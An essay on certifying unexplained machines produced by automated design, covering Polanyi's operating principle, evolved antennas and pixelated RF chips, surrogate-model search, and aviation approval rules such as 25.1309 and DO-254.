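# Unexplainable technology: certifying machines whose working principles nobody can trace

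## What an unexplainable machine is, and what a certificate claims

An unexplained machine is one that performs its function although nobody can say how its parts work together to do so. Many recent examples come from automated design systems, which are programs that generate a design, score it, revise it and repeat, while people choose little or nothing about the resulting form. Engineers have used these programs to produce circuits, antennas and load-bearing structures that outperform human designs, and even the people who commissioned them have struggled to analyze some of them. Such machines are popularly called "unexplainable", but "unexplained" is safer because usually nobody can show that an explanation will never be found.

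Before a machine goes into an aircraft, a hospital or a power grid, a certifier usually has to approve it. The certifier may be a regulator, an auditor or an approved private body. When a machine is unexplained, the test results may be excellent, but the certifier doesn't get the designer's account of how it works, which would normally be in the file. How much this matters depends on what the explanation was for and on exactly what statement the certifier signs.

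### Operating principles

The missing page would have held the machine's operating principle, the account of how its parts work together to achieve its purpose. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who called it the "operational principle" and made it central to *Personal Knowledge* (1958). In that book, he held that every part of a machine has a reason one can specify, that the operating principle sets out the whole chain of reasons, and that nobody can find this chain in physics and chemistry alone (passages collected in Beira, *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, 2026).

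Polanyi had argued the point four years earlier in *Rules of Rightness*, a lecture that fed into the book. He imagines that you make an exact physical and chemical map of a machine without knowing its purpose. From the map you could predict every configuration the machine might take up in any circumstances, but you could not tell which of these events were the machine running properly and which were a breakdown. For that you must first guess what the machine is for and how it achieves it. Once you have guessed that a clock keeps time, that weights drive it and that a pendulum controls its speed, physical measurements become useful, and may even help you turn a household clock into an instrument for astronomers.

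A machine's success and failure need different kinds of explanation. A boiler's operating principle explains how it raises steam, but not why it bursts. When a boiler bursts, engineers explain it through physics and chemistry, by strain or corrosion.

A device's purpose can determine what kind of device it is. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, recalls two lamp manufacturers who disagreed over whether the new sodium lamps counted as "neon lights" under an agreement between them. An important argument against counting them was that people use sodium lamps to see other things, whereas neon lights are meant to be looked at.

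Unlike Polanyi's mystery object, the unexplained machines that come out of automated design have a known purpose, because somebody wrote it down as the objective, the score that the design system is built to raise. The certifier can therefore tell success from failure in a machine's output, but he cannot judge its internal parts in the same way. If an inspector finds one strip of metal slightly thinner than the drawing specifies, nobody can say whether this is a fault.

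An unexplainable machine may not even have a chain of reasons to find. *Life's Irreducible Structure* (Polanyi, 1968) opens with a dictionary definition of a machine as interrelated parts, "each with a definite function". Human designers give each part a function because they divide a problem in order to solve it. An automated search need not do this, and the resulting design may have no such division of labour. Some of these designs would not be machines under the strict definition, but it seems more sensible to keep calling them machines and drop the requirement that each part have a definite function.

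(Software designers have borrowed Polanyi's term for something shallower. In Essence of Software's *The operational principle* it means a scenario that explains how a product works from the user's side, such as calling a lift by pressing a button. An unexplained machine nearly always has an account of that sort.)

Certifiers usually approve types of machine rather than single specimens, so Polanyi's account of what defines a type bears directly on certificates. In Polanyi's view, the operating principle defines the type. Steam engines vary endlessly in size and material, yet a court that knows the principle can identify them, even when they are broken. In *What Engineers Can Do but Physicists Can't*, Agler discusses the philosopher Tihamér Margitay's objection that industrial standards define nuts and bolts perfectly well by their dimensions and chemical composition. Agler thinks the objection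 is effective against this argument. He suggests that Polanyi could deny that nuts and bolts are machines, but Agler finds that reply a little ad hoc. He puts more weight on a separate argument, that a physical description cannot settle what an arrangement of matter is, because the same arrangement could serve as several different machines, or could arise by cosmic chance and be no machine at all.

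If nobody knows how a machine works, nobody knows which variations between specimens are harmless. The certifier then has to define the type by its physical details, as a standards body defines a bolt. The definition may need to be even narrower than that, because a circuit evolved to tell two audio tones apart performed worse on another chip of the same model.

### Three situations that people confuse

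"Nobody knows how it works" can describe three quite different states of knowledge, and they leave the certifier in very different positions.

A machine is calculable if scientists know the physical laws and can calculate its behaviour, but no short explanation of that behaviour exists. A riderless bicycle is an everyday example. When pushed, it steers itself out of a fall within a certain range of speeds. The usual explanations are that the spinning front wheel acts as a gyroscope, or that the wheel touches the ground behind the steering axis and so trails like a caster on a shopping trolley. In *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects*, Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues (2011) used stability calculations to design a bicycle with neither effect. Extra wheels spinning backwards cancelled the gyroscopic effect, and the front wheel touched the ground ahead of the steering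 axis. The bicycle still recovered when they knocked it sideways.

The equations were a better guide than either textbook explanation. A self-stable bicycle steers towards the side on which it is falling, which brings it upright again. This steering depends on the bicycle's geometry and mass distribution as well as the two textbook effects, and researchers know of no simple mechanism that every self-stable bicycle must have. The gap in the explanation is fairly small, since everybody knows what the wheels and handlebars are for. In a machine such as the Princeton radio chips, whose layouts came from an automated design system, the gap covers most of the device.

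Static electricity is less well understood. People have measured it for centuries, but no model reproduces it reliably. Researchers rank materials in a "triboelectric series", with those that charge positively, such as glass, near the top and those that charge negatively, such as Teflon, near the bottom. According to Physics Today's *The enduring puzzle of static electricity*, two experiments can rank the same materials differently, and two pieces of the same material can charge each other, which the series cannot explain. Yet many photocopiers charge their toner by friction, and offices depend on them. Such a machine is measured-only. The audio-tone circuit is also measured-only, because the people who analysed it could not reproduce its behaviour in simulation.

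The third situation is that nobody has tried to explain the machine. Most offices have a spreadsheet that a former colleague built and that gives the right totals every month, though nobody has ever followed its formulas. The formulas are all there to read, so the spreadsheet is merely unexamined. It lacks an explanation because nobody has spent the time or money to work one out.

With a calculable machine, the certifier can check the simulator against a moderate number of measurements and then use it to explore conditions that nobody has tested. The certifier of a measured-only machine knows what it did under the conditions where somebody measured it, but has little basis for inferring what it does between them. The machine may also have a hidden dependency, a condition that it relies on but its specification does not mention. A recent example seems to come from static electricity. Science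 News' *A static electricity mystery comes to the surface* (2026) reports that a layer of carbon compounds determines how identical materials charge, so an experimenter who specified only the material would have left out the condition that determined the result.

A design team can easily write "nobody can explain it" about a machine that nobody has examined. A certifier who reads this should ask who tried to explain the machine, with what instruments and for how long.

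### Opaque process, opaque product

A person may be unable to follow how a machine was designed, or how the finished machine works. Either can occur without the other, though public discussion of automated design tends to conflate them. Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque to someone who does not or cannot know its relevant steps.

An opaque design process can produce a machine that people can explain. Suppose a program tries a million gear trains, by a route that no human could retrace, and ends with an ordinary one. Anybody can work out its gear ratio by counting teeth. Opaque processes are also much older than computers. *Personal Knowledge*, in the passages that Beira quotes, describes cloth and steel manufacture as depending on know-how that nobody can fully specify. Builders could still calculate what a steel beam would carry.

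The reverse case, in which the design process is understood but the resulting machine is not, is more troublesome. An evolutionary search is a simple procedure that makes small random changes to a design, scores the results, keeps the ones that do no worse, and repeats. An engineer can log every step and rerun the program from the same starting point. The log shows that each feature came from a random change that did not lower the score, but it does not show what the feature does. An auditor could approve every line of the software and every entry in the log without getting any closer to the machine's operating principle.

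Evidence about how a machine was designed and evidence about the machine itself are therefore poor substitutes for each other. A certifier who requires an explainable design method may still get a machine that nobody can explain, and may reject an ordinary gear train because the method that produced it was opaque.

### What the certificate claims

Under the legal wording, a certificate claims with confidence C that every machine of type T meets requirement R under every condition in operating domain D. The operating domain is the stated range of conditions the certificate covers, and C measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim.

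In this invented example, the machine is an antenna for a small drone. Its type is a particular drawing, alloy and manufacturing process. R is a minimum signal strength in every direction above the horizon. D covers temperatures from −40 to 60 °C, on one named airframe, with up to two millimetres of ice. C is 95 per cent.

R often contains a probability of its own, such as "fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours". C then measures how well the evidence supports the claim that the true failure rate is below that limit. People regularly confuse these two numbers, and a certificate that gives only one of them is incomplete.

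The form assumes that somebody can write R down. In *Developing a Grounded View of AI*, Mao and Hong (2025) describe how conventional engineering treats quality as conformity to specified requirements, and the difference between actual and expected output as a random variable that engineers can bound statistically. They argue that this breaks down for generative AI because nobody can define the expected output in advance for most real inputs. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, but it separates the problem of specifying what a machine should do from the problem of explaining how it works. Engineers could write a precise requirement for the drone antenna without understanding how it works, whereas R would be hard to write for a chatbot even if someone could explain its workings.

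The claim has no term for the operating principle, so a certificate has never logically required anyone to know how the machine works. In practice, though, knowing the principle helped certifiers support the claim. They could judge which differences between specimens were harmless, and so how widely to draw the type. They could also judge which conditions could matter, and so what D had to include. If the antenna works only because of a particular coat of paint, somebody who understands the antenna will put the paint in the specification. Knowing the principle also gave certifiers reason to believe that a machine that passed at 20 °C and at 40 °C would pass at 30 °C.

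An operating principle also gives a certifier something to refute. Polanyi's example is the perpetual motion wheel that the Marquis of Worcester described in 1663, which weights on the rim were supposed to keep turning forever. A certifier can reject the wheel without building it, because its alleged principle contradicts the conservation of energy. An unexplained machine comes with no stated principle, so a certifier can't reject it this way.

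### Verification, validation and the assurance case

Engineers use verification to check whether a machine meets the requirement as written. They use validation to check whether a machine that meets the requirement will do what its users need in the place where they will use it.

Automated design puts more strain on validation. Suppose an engineer wants a warm room and sets the objective as a thermostat reading of 20 °C. A search might well produce a controller that heats the thermostat and leaves the room cold. It would pass verification because it meets the stated objective. A reviewer who knew the operating principle would see the problem in the design, but a reviewer who didn't would have to install the controller and check whether the room warmed up. Testing a machine has always been about practical questions like this. In a 1960s lecture that Beira reproduces, Polanyi remarked that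 such testing shows whether a machine is feasible in practice and does not verify any laws of nature.

An assurance case is a document that combines the checks into a structured argument, with evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. It splits the certificate's claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence or a stated assumption. For the antenna, these might include that the tested specimens represent the type, that the test conditions cover D, and that performance depends on nothing outside the specification. In an ordinary assurance case, a well-understood operating principle supports several of these claims at once, often without anybody writing it down. The designer of an unexplained machine has to support each of them some other way, and the last is usually the hardest.

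The designer, normally the manufacturer, sets the objective, runs the design system and writes the assurance case. The certifier, who did not make the machine, must find the weak point in the assurance case. The operator agrees to stay within the operating domain, D. Liability varies between jurisdictions, but the manufacturer generally remains liable after approval, and an operator who leaves D takes on a share of the liability. The design software cannot be liable because it has no legal personality. If an unexplained machine injures someone, all of these parties may find it hard to show what caused the harm, and the injured person may find it hardest.

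A certifier can use three sources of evidence. Testing means running specimens of the machine under chosen conditions and inferring how the type will behave in the rest of its operating domain. Proof or enforcement means either showing mathematically that the machine cannot leave safe limits, or fitting a run-time monitor, a simple and separately checked device that overrides the machine if it leaves them. Investigation means taking the machine apart, physically or in simulation, to work out as much of its operating principle as the claim requires.

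## How automated design produces machines nobody can explain

The radio chips and antennas that newspapers call unexplainable come mostly from two methods. In evolutionary search, a program alters designs at random and keeps the better ones. In inverse design, engineers specify the behaviour they want and a program searches for a design that produces it. That program usually relies on a surrogate model, a neural network trained to quickly predict the results of a slow physical simulation. The methods overlap because inverse-design programs often use evolutionary search.

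### Evolutionary search, step by step

An evolutionary search needs an encoding, a way of writing any candidate design as data. For a flat metal circuit, the encoding can be a grid of ones and zeros, with 1 for metal and 0 for bare board. The program fills a first population with random grids and scores each one against the objective, usually by simulating it. It then selects parents, favouring high scorers, and makes offspring from them. Crossover joins part of one parent to part of another, and mutation flips a few cells at random. The offspring replace most of the old population, and the cycle repeats until a candidate meets the target or the computing budget runs out.

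The simplest version keeps only one design at a time. Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California (USC), uses it to design radio-frequency chips, the parts that send and receive signals in phones and car radars. According to *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026), an article on the university's own website, the program divides up to seven layers of metal into tiny pixels and starts from a shape that an engineer would recognise, such as a spiral. It then adds or removes one pixel of metal at a time and runs a full simulation after each change. The program keeps the change if the circuit improved and undoes it if not. After thousands of changes, the layout looks like a QR code.

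Even a 16 by 16 grid, with 256 cells, allows 2^256 possible layouts, or about 10^77. Chenna puts the number for a single component in one of his designs at 10^324, equivalent to about 1,076 on-off choices. No program can try more than a tiny fraction of these. Evolutionary search can still find good layouts because similar layouts often have similar scores, so it makes sense to look for better layouts by making small changes to good ones. The search may not find the best layout, and nobody could tell if it did.

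NASA flew a product of this method twenty years ago. Its Space Technology 5 mission needed X-band microwave antennas for three small satellites. Hornby, Lohn and Linden ran two evolutionary searches, one that encoded each antenna as a tree of construction instructions and one that encoded it as a list of numbers. They built the best antenna from each search, and both outperformed the one that the mission's contractor had designed by hand, which Lohn, Hornby and colleagues describe as a quadrifilar helix (four wires wound in a spiral).

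*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the satellites' antennas were already in flight-qualification testing when a new orbit changed what they had to do. The engineers adjusted the objective and reran the searches. They had a new design in less than a month, according to SpaceRef's *‘Borg’ Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna*. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006.

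ST5 is good evidence that an evolved machine can pass a demanding approval process, but weaker evidence that evolution beats human designers, because the evolved antenna was compared with only one antenna from one contractor. The redesign also has a drawback for certifiers. When human designers adapt an antenna to a new orbit, they usually keep its operating principle, so some of the old test evidence still applies. A new evolutionary search may produce an antenna that works differently, and if nobody knows how either antenna works, nobody can tell which of the old results still apply.

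### Inverse design with a surrogate model

Full electromagnetic simulation takes seconds or minutes per layout, which is a serious problem for a method meant to score a million of them. The surrogate model saves most of that time. *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner* (Zhou, Chang and Widén, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of the procedure, from specification to working hardware.

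The machine is a Doherty amplifier, a common type in mobile networks. Its main transistor handles weak signals alone, and an auxiliary transistor joins in when the signal is strong. A metal network called the combiner connects their outputs to the load and lets each transistor change the electrical conditions in which the other works. A well-designed combiner keeps the amplifier efficient well below full power, where it operates much of the time with modern signals.

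The designers began by working out what the combiner had to do. With V for voltage, I for current, and the letters m and a for the main and auxiliary transistors, the requirement has this form:

V_m = Z11·I_m + Z12·I_a

V_a = Z12·I_m + Z22·I_a

They used simulations of the transistors to calculate the three complex numbers Z11, Z12 and Z22 at the amplifier's centre frequency, 2.75 GHz. Any piece of metal with those three values would work, whatever its shape.

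The combiner could be any pattern of metal on a 15 by 15 grid, which gives 2^225 layouts, or about 5 × 10^67. A script generated 77,000 random patterns, checked that metal connected the ports, and simulated each one. The simulations took about 129 hours on a desktop processor, at 24 seconds each with four running at once. Rotations, reflections and similar operations turned each simulated pattern into eight training examples.

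The designers then trained a neural network to predict each pattern's scattering parameters, or S-parameters. These are complex numbers that describe how much of a signal entering at one port comes out at each port, and how its phase shifts. The network's predictions were off by 0.068 on average. Zhou and colleagues call this high accuracy, though the real and imaginary parts of S-parameters can only range from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that the network is less accurate for small values.

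An evolutionary search came next, with 4,000 layouts in each generation and at most 240 generations. The ten best layouts survived unchanged. Up to 30 per cent of each generation were random newcomers, crossover recombined rows of two parents, and mutation flipped between 1 and 10 per cent of the pixels. Each layout's score was

F = 1/(e + 0.00001),

where e measures how far the predicted S-parameters lie from the target. The program adds up the errors in the real parts and the errors in the imaginary parts, and takes the larger sum as e. The small constant prevents division by zero.

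The search scored at most 960,000 layouts, fewer than one in 10^61 of those possible. Scoring all 960,000 by full simulation would have taken about 67 days on the same computer. The surrogate scored thousands of layouts within a second.

The search produced two different layouts for the same target. The designers confirmed both by full simulation and built them into otherwise identical amplifiers. In simulation, the amplifiers had a peak efficiency above 78 per cent, and above 60 per cent at about an eighth of full power. On the bench, the peaks were 74 and 76 per cent, and efficiency at the lower power was between 51 and 55 per cent. The shortfall may come from the transistors or the assembly rather than the pixels, but a designer who understood the combiner would have some idea whether to suspect it.

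### When the surrogate is wrong

Surrogates are least reliable where a small change to a design has a large effect on its performance. *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) shows a layout of interleaved metal strips in which adding one pixel substantially changes how much signal gets through. A neural network mostly interpolates between its training examples, so it tends to smooth over such jumps. The search makes this worse because it picks the layout with the highest predicted score, which may be high only because the surrogate overrated that layout. Saha and colleagues warn that surrogate errors can lead a search to structures that fail in full simulation.

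Their remedy is to bring the simulator back into the search. They use a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a layout remains, with the wanted response as a guide. At selected steps the program takes a group of half-finished layouts, estimates the clean layout x that each is approaching, and simulates these estimates to get their responses z. It then shifts each estimate to

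x + ρK(y − z),

where y is the wanted response and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The matrix K comes from comparing members of the group to see which differences in layout went with which differences in response. If layouts with more metal in one corner tended to let more signal through, and more signal is wanted, the correction adds metal in that corner. The program works entirely from such correlations. At no stage does it need, or produce, a reason why metal in that corner should help.

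Automated design still needs the simulator, even with more training data. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026) describes a generator and a surrogate trained on about 1.26 million simulated circuit boards, but its method still uses the full simulator to steer the search. Chenna avoids surrogates, calculating that simulating enough training examples for his many-layered chips would take several decades. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) uses a diffusion model to propose multi-layer parts and a surrogate to rank them, though those parts may be less complicated than his.

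The final full simulation therefore gives a certifier much better evidence than the surrogate's score. An approval file that reports only the surrogate's prediction contains evidence about a neural network but very little about the machine.

### The Princeton radio chips

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University did much to bring this method to radio chips. Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu and Sengupta reported an early success in *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023). They trained a surrogate for flat metal structures on a chip and used it to design a power amplifier's output network, which passes the signal from the transistors to whatever the amplifier drives. They described the resulting shape as "seemingly arbitrary-looking".

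The finished amplifier worked from 30 to 94 GHz, a band wider than its centre frequency. Across that band, its maximum output ranged from 16.7 to 19.5 dBm, or roughly 47 to 89 milliwatts. Its power-added efficiency, the share of the supplied power that it adds to the signal, ranged from 16 to 24.7 per cent.

In December 2024, researchers from Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a more general version in *Nature Communications*. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets a designer specify how a structure radiates as well as how it passes signals between its ports. The researchers say it produces designs in minutes.

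Sengupta gave an update in a 2026 article for IEEE Spectrum, *AI Is Designing Radio Chips That Humans Couldn't Even Imagine*. According to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, he describes a system that learned to explore layouts by playing against itself, as the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go. A diffusion model now produces a structure ready for fabrication in about six minutes.

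Accounts differ on how good the chips are. Boing Boing reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* reports that the layouts matched the work of experienced engineers and sometimes outperformed it. Neither article names a rival chip or gives its figures, and they don't corroborate each other because both describe the same group's work. I am inclined to believe the weaker claim, from Electronics For You.

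The opaque part of these chips is also smaller than the headlines suggest. Electronics For You explains that engineers still choose the circuit's architecture and how its components connect, while the software designs the shape of the metal. The transistors in a Princeton amplifier work as they do in any other amplifier, but nobody can explain why the metal between them is shaped the way it is.

Both articles concentrate on the prototypes that worked, and neither reports how many candidates failed. Hackaday's *Bruteforcing Accidental Antenna Designs* (2026) describes less successful results from a hobbyist called Janne, who had almost no experience of antenna design and adapted a program for designing optical structures to search for antennas. The resulting designs looked odd, and the ones Janne built on real boards performed unimpressively, although they roughly matched their simulations.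 A strange shape is therefore poor evidence of a superior design, because random search produces strange shapes whether or not they are any good.

### Where the opacity comes from

Zhou and colleagues scored each layout only by the error in its S-parameters. Two layouts with the same error get the same score, even if an engineer could easily explain one and couldn't explain the other. The search returns whichever layout it happens to reach, and that layout is very unlikely to be one an engineer could easily explain.

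A rough count shows how rare tidy layouts are, using symmetry as a crude stand-in for tidiness. If the left half of a 15 by 15 grid must mirror the right half, only 120 of the 225 cells are free, so about one layout in 4 × 10^31 is symmetrical. A program that isn't built to favor symmetry will almost never return a symmetrical design, unless symmetry improves the score or the search starts from a symmetrical layout and stays near it. Legible layouts must be rarer still if legibility requires more than symmetry.

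Designers add conditions on form when they care about them. Chenna's program only produces layouts that existing chip factories can make. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* describes optical chip components, up to 500 times smaller than conventional ones, whose designers limited how sharply the structures could curve so that the components could be manufactured. A limit on curvature is easy to write down, and factories will object if it is missing. There is no agreed formula for how easily an engineer could understand a layout, and factories don't ask for one.

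A machine also becomes harder to explain when its design loses separate modules. Engineers usually build a conventional Doherty combiner as a chain of networks, each with a name and a job. Some match the transistors to the load, others compensate for unwanted effects inside the transistors, and another makes the two transistors interact correctly. If the amplifier is inefficient, an engineer can test each network in turn. Zhou and colleagues replaced the entire chain with one sheet of pixels.

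The human designers removed those modules before any search began, by adopting a "black-box" theory that describes the combiner only by its behaviour at the ports. They chose it partly because designing each section separately would have been awkward for a program. Earlier engineers who used the same theory built the combiner from ordinary transmission lines and capacitors, so its parts at least had familiar functions, unlike those of the pixel grid.

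Without modules, one part can do several jobs. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related amplifier, built with only 5,000 simulated layouts as a starting point. A single pixelated structure in it combines the power of two transistors, adjusts the load on each, matches impedances and corrects the phase. The same strip of metal may contribute to all four. An engineer who widens the strip to improve the matching may spoil the phase, and can predict whether this will happen only by simulating the whole structure again.

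Parts can also compensate for each other's apparent faults. Gruet describes a low-noise amplifier from Chenna's program in which every stage looks wrong by textbook standards, although together the stages perform better than conventional designs. An engineer reviewing the stages individually would reject each one. Human designers avoid such arrangements because they have to think about one stage at a time, whereas the program simulates the complete circuit and does not require each stage to meet textbook standards.

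### Automated designs that people can read

Much automated design produces machines that engineers can explain. An AI agent designed VerCore, a 2026 processor, in the kind of hardware description language that human engineers use. ArchAgent, another system from 2026, searches for cache policies, the rules by which a processor decides what to discard when its small, fast memory is full. It writes these policies as program code. In both cases, an engineer can find a particular part of the design and work out what it does.

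Whether people can understand an automated design depends largely on how the program encodes it. A program that builds designs from named modules and instructions uses some of the structure people built into the language, which a program that flips pixels lacks. Both may search enormous spaces by trial and error, so the amount of automation is a poor guide to whether anyone will understand the result. Software has drawn most of the detailed layout of digital chips for decades, and engineers can still explain those chips because they can trace the layout back to a description they can read.

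Even when code is readable, it can be hard to explain why it works well. Suppose a cache policy discards an item after it has gone unused for a certain number of accesses, unless a particular earlier instruction loaded it. Any programmer could predict what this policy would discard next. Explaining why it beats its rivals on real programs is harder, and the answer depends on the programs as much as on the policy. A certifier would still be far better off than with the pixelated combiner, because he could look for cases in which the policy performs badly. Machine-designed adders and sorting networks fall somewhere in between, since they can be baffling to read yet simple enough for a mathematical proof that they work.

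### Whether people really cannot understand them

Chenna, a student at USC, told Gruet that "at this point" the designers there have no explanation for why the geometries work. His supervisor, Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly thirty years, says he can't explain "at this time" why the computer's designs are better than his own. Neither man claims that no explanation exists. Gruet's article doesn't describe any attempt to find one, and Chenna, who published eight papers in eight months, probably didn't spend much of that time analyzing old layouts.

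There are good reasons to think an attempt to explain these structures would make progress. Like the riderless bicycle, they are calculable, so a simulator can compute the response of any layout. Engineers can also experiment more freely on a simulated layout than on a real one. At the 24 seconds per simulation that Zhou and colleagues report, an engineer could flip each of a combiner's 225 pixels in turn and record the effect in an hour and a half. Flipping every pair of pixels, 25,200 in all, would take about 42 hours with four simulations running at a time. Some pixels would probably turn out not to matter, and others might form groups that act together.

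The engineer would end up with a large table. To get an operating principle from it, he would have to find a much shorter description that still predicted the combiner's behaviour, and one may not exist. The sensitivity that Saha and colleagues found makes one less likely, since a layout that responds sharply to one pixel may respond just as sharply to combinations of three or four. Two combiners met the same target, and an explanation of the first might be of no use for the second. After weeks of work, the engineer would therefore understand only one layout, while the program could produce a new one by the afternoon.

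That imbalance of effort seems to me the best explanation of the present ignorance.

Opaque designs have become easier to produce but not to analyse, and engineering groups get their papers and products from working chips, so they have little incentive to explain them. There is good evidence that nobody has explained the radio chips' layouts. Showing that nobody can explain them would require evidence that people had tried as seriously as they have with the evolved tone-discriminating circuit or the machine-designed gravitational-wave detectors, and failed.

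### The price of a legible design

If legibility is worth having, a designer can ask the search for it. One way is to add a second term to the objective. Saha and colleagues describe the general form, in which the program minimises

Φ(x) + λR(x).

Here Φ(x) is the layout's error against the target, R(x) is a penalty for undesirable forms, and λ sets the penalty's weight. R might penalise ragged edges, or distance from layouts that engineers already accept. Another way is to fix a template, such as a spiral with adjustable width and spacing, and let the program change only those dimensions. The template makes the result familiar, but the program cannot find good layouts that don't fit it.

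Restricting a search to legible layouts may not worsen the result, and could even improve it. The restriction cannot raise the best achievable score, because every layout that satisfies it was also available without it, but no search finds the best layout among 10^67. A restricted search concentrates the same effort on a much smaller space, and if engineers chose that space well, it may find a better layout than the free search would have. Only measurement can settle how the restriction affects a given machine.

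The Princeton group's system could be used to measure how much performance engineers give up for a layout they can analyse. Electronics For You reports that the system has one mode for unconventional layouts with maximum performance and another for layouts closer to traditional designs, which engineers can more easily analyse, debug and validate. The article gives no figures for the performance lost in the second mode. A fair test would run both modes with the same specification and computing budget, then build and compare the best design from each.

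The closest thing to a measurement of how much efficiency a conventional design gives up comes from the list of rival amplifiers that Zhou and colleagues compiled for their first paper. One rival, a Doherty amplifier from 2016, is based on the same black-box theory but uses conventional circuit elements in its combiner. It reached 68 per cent efficiency at peak and 52 per cent at about an eighth of full power. The two pixelated amplifiers reached 74 to 76 per cent and 51 to 55 per cent. All three circuits are almost the same size relative to wavelength. On these numbers, the conventional combiner lowered efficiency by six to eight percentage points at peak and made very little difference at the lower power, where a Doherty amplifier is supposed to be most useful.

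The comparison is loose. The 2016 amplifier works at 1.95 GHz and the pixelated ones at 2.75 GHz, where high efficiency is generally harder to get, and the amplifiers differ in more than their combiners. Another conventional Doherty amplifier, from 2022, complicates the comparison further. It uses an extra technique to shape the signal's harmonics and reached about 64 per cent efficiency at an eighth of full power, well above either pixelated design, though at only 1.8 GHz. The engineers' work elsewhere in the circuit apparently mattered more than the shape of the combiner.

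Gruet reports that design cycles of six months to a year can shrink to days or a couple of weeks with Chenna's program, which accounts for much of its commercial appeal. A program that searches among legible layouts would keep much of that saving, because the saving comes from automation. A manufacturer should weigh any performance such a program gives up against the time its engineers would otherwise spend debugging a layout they can't read.

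How much performance a legible layout sacrifices also depends on how demanding the specification is. Saha and colleagues point out that many layouts of differing quality can produce nearly identical responses, and they want a search to return one that is both interpretable and possible to make. Where the specification leaves some slack, such a layout may well exist with no loss of performance. Near the limit of what metal can do, few layouts may remain, and perhaps none of them is legible. Certification requires only that the machine meet its requirement, so a manufacturer who submits an opaque design should be able to say whether a legible one would have met the same requirement and whether anyone searched for one.

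## Checking what the approval rules ask for

Approval rules can require a manufacturer to provide evidence about the product, evidence about the design process, or an account of the operating principle. The maker of an unexplained machine can provide evidence about the product and often about the design process. Aviation, medicines and machinery law combine these requirements differently, but none of them explicitly requires that somebody know how the machine works. The difficulties come from clauses that manufacturers used to satisfy easily because somebody knew how the machine worked.

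### Aviation: failure rates and design mistakes

Airliner systems in the US must satisfy rule 25.1309, which requires the worst failures to be the rarest. A catastrophic failure condition, which usually means the loss of the aircraft and many deaths, must be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause it. The Federal Aviation Administration's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type.

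The limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from the FAA's guidance, not from the rule itself, according to the reference article *AC 25.1309-1*. The reasoning behind the number was fairly rough. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and their systems caused about a tenth of these, which gives one accident per ten million hours from all systems. The FAA then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, so it allowed each one to occur once per billion hours. The result fits the legal definition quite well. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the fleet accumulates 375 million hours, and a condition exactly at the limit would occur about 0.4 times on average.

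Nobody can run a machine for billions of test hours, so manufacturers reach the number by analysis. They list the ways each part can fail, give each failure a rate based on experience, and work out which combinations would be catastrophic. An older text of 25.1309, reproduced by CustomsMobile, required an analysis of possible failure modes, with tests only where necessary. The FAA (2024) standardized the criteria for these assessments across an airliner's systems, including flight controls and engines.

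Failure analysis normally relies on the operating principle to predict what a machine will do when a given part stops working. For a calculable machine, simulation can make that prediction instead. For example, simulating Zhou and colleagues' combiner with its pixels flipped one at a time would show which ones the amplifier needs. Simulation is not available for a measured-only machine, such as the evolved audio-tone circuit, so its manufacturer would have to break real specimens and could not be sure of having broken them in every way that matters.

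The billion-hour figure also covers only failures, and the greater worry with an unexplained machine is a mistake in its design. A summary of the terms by the training firm Sassofia (2023) distinguishes failures from errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. A design error is present in every unit from the first day, so data on how often parts wear out don't help estimate it. Regulators ask for a disciplined development process rather than the probability of a design error. Sassofia explains that the controls first used for software spread to whole aircraft functions as aircraft systems became more integrated.

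### Tracing requirements to parts

Those controls appear in two industry standards, DO-178C for airborne software and DO-254 for airborne electronic hardware, mainly custom and programmable chips. Both require tracing in two directions. A reviewer must be able to start from any requirement and find the part of the design that implements it and the test that checks it. The reviewer must also be able to trace any part of the design back to the requirement it serves, which reveals functions that nobody asked for.

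An unexplained machine can usually pass in the first direction, from requirement to implementation. The combiner had a precise requirement, the sheet of metal implements it, and a bench measurement checks it. In the other direction, every pixel traces to that same requirement, so the tracing is either impossible or uninformative. A reviewer who accepts it still doesn't know whether the metal also does something unwanted. ONR's *Characterisation of AI*, a report on the website of the UK's nuclear regulator, includes a diagram of this gap, labelled a "lack of traceability of design intent".

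The standards also cover derived requirements, which arise when a design choice creates a need that the original specification didn't mention. An engineer who chooses a chip that misbehaves below a certain voltage has to write down a minimum voltage and report it to the safety assessors. A hidden dependency is in effect a derived requirement that nobody has written down. This is the most serious way an unexplained machine can fail DO-178C or DO-254, because the paperwork can look complete even though the requirement is missing.

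One way around the problem is DO-254's category of simple hardware, which needs much less evidence about how its designers worked. An item is simple if a comprehensive set of tests and analyses can show that it works correctly in all foreseeable operating conditions, with no anomalous behaviour. The definition requires thorough checking but not an understanding of how the item works. An evolved circuit that adds two four-bit numbers has only 256 possible inputs, so a manufacturer could test all of them across the range of temperatures and voltages. The audio-tone circuit would not qualify, because it did worse on a second chip.

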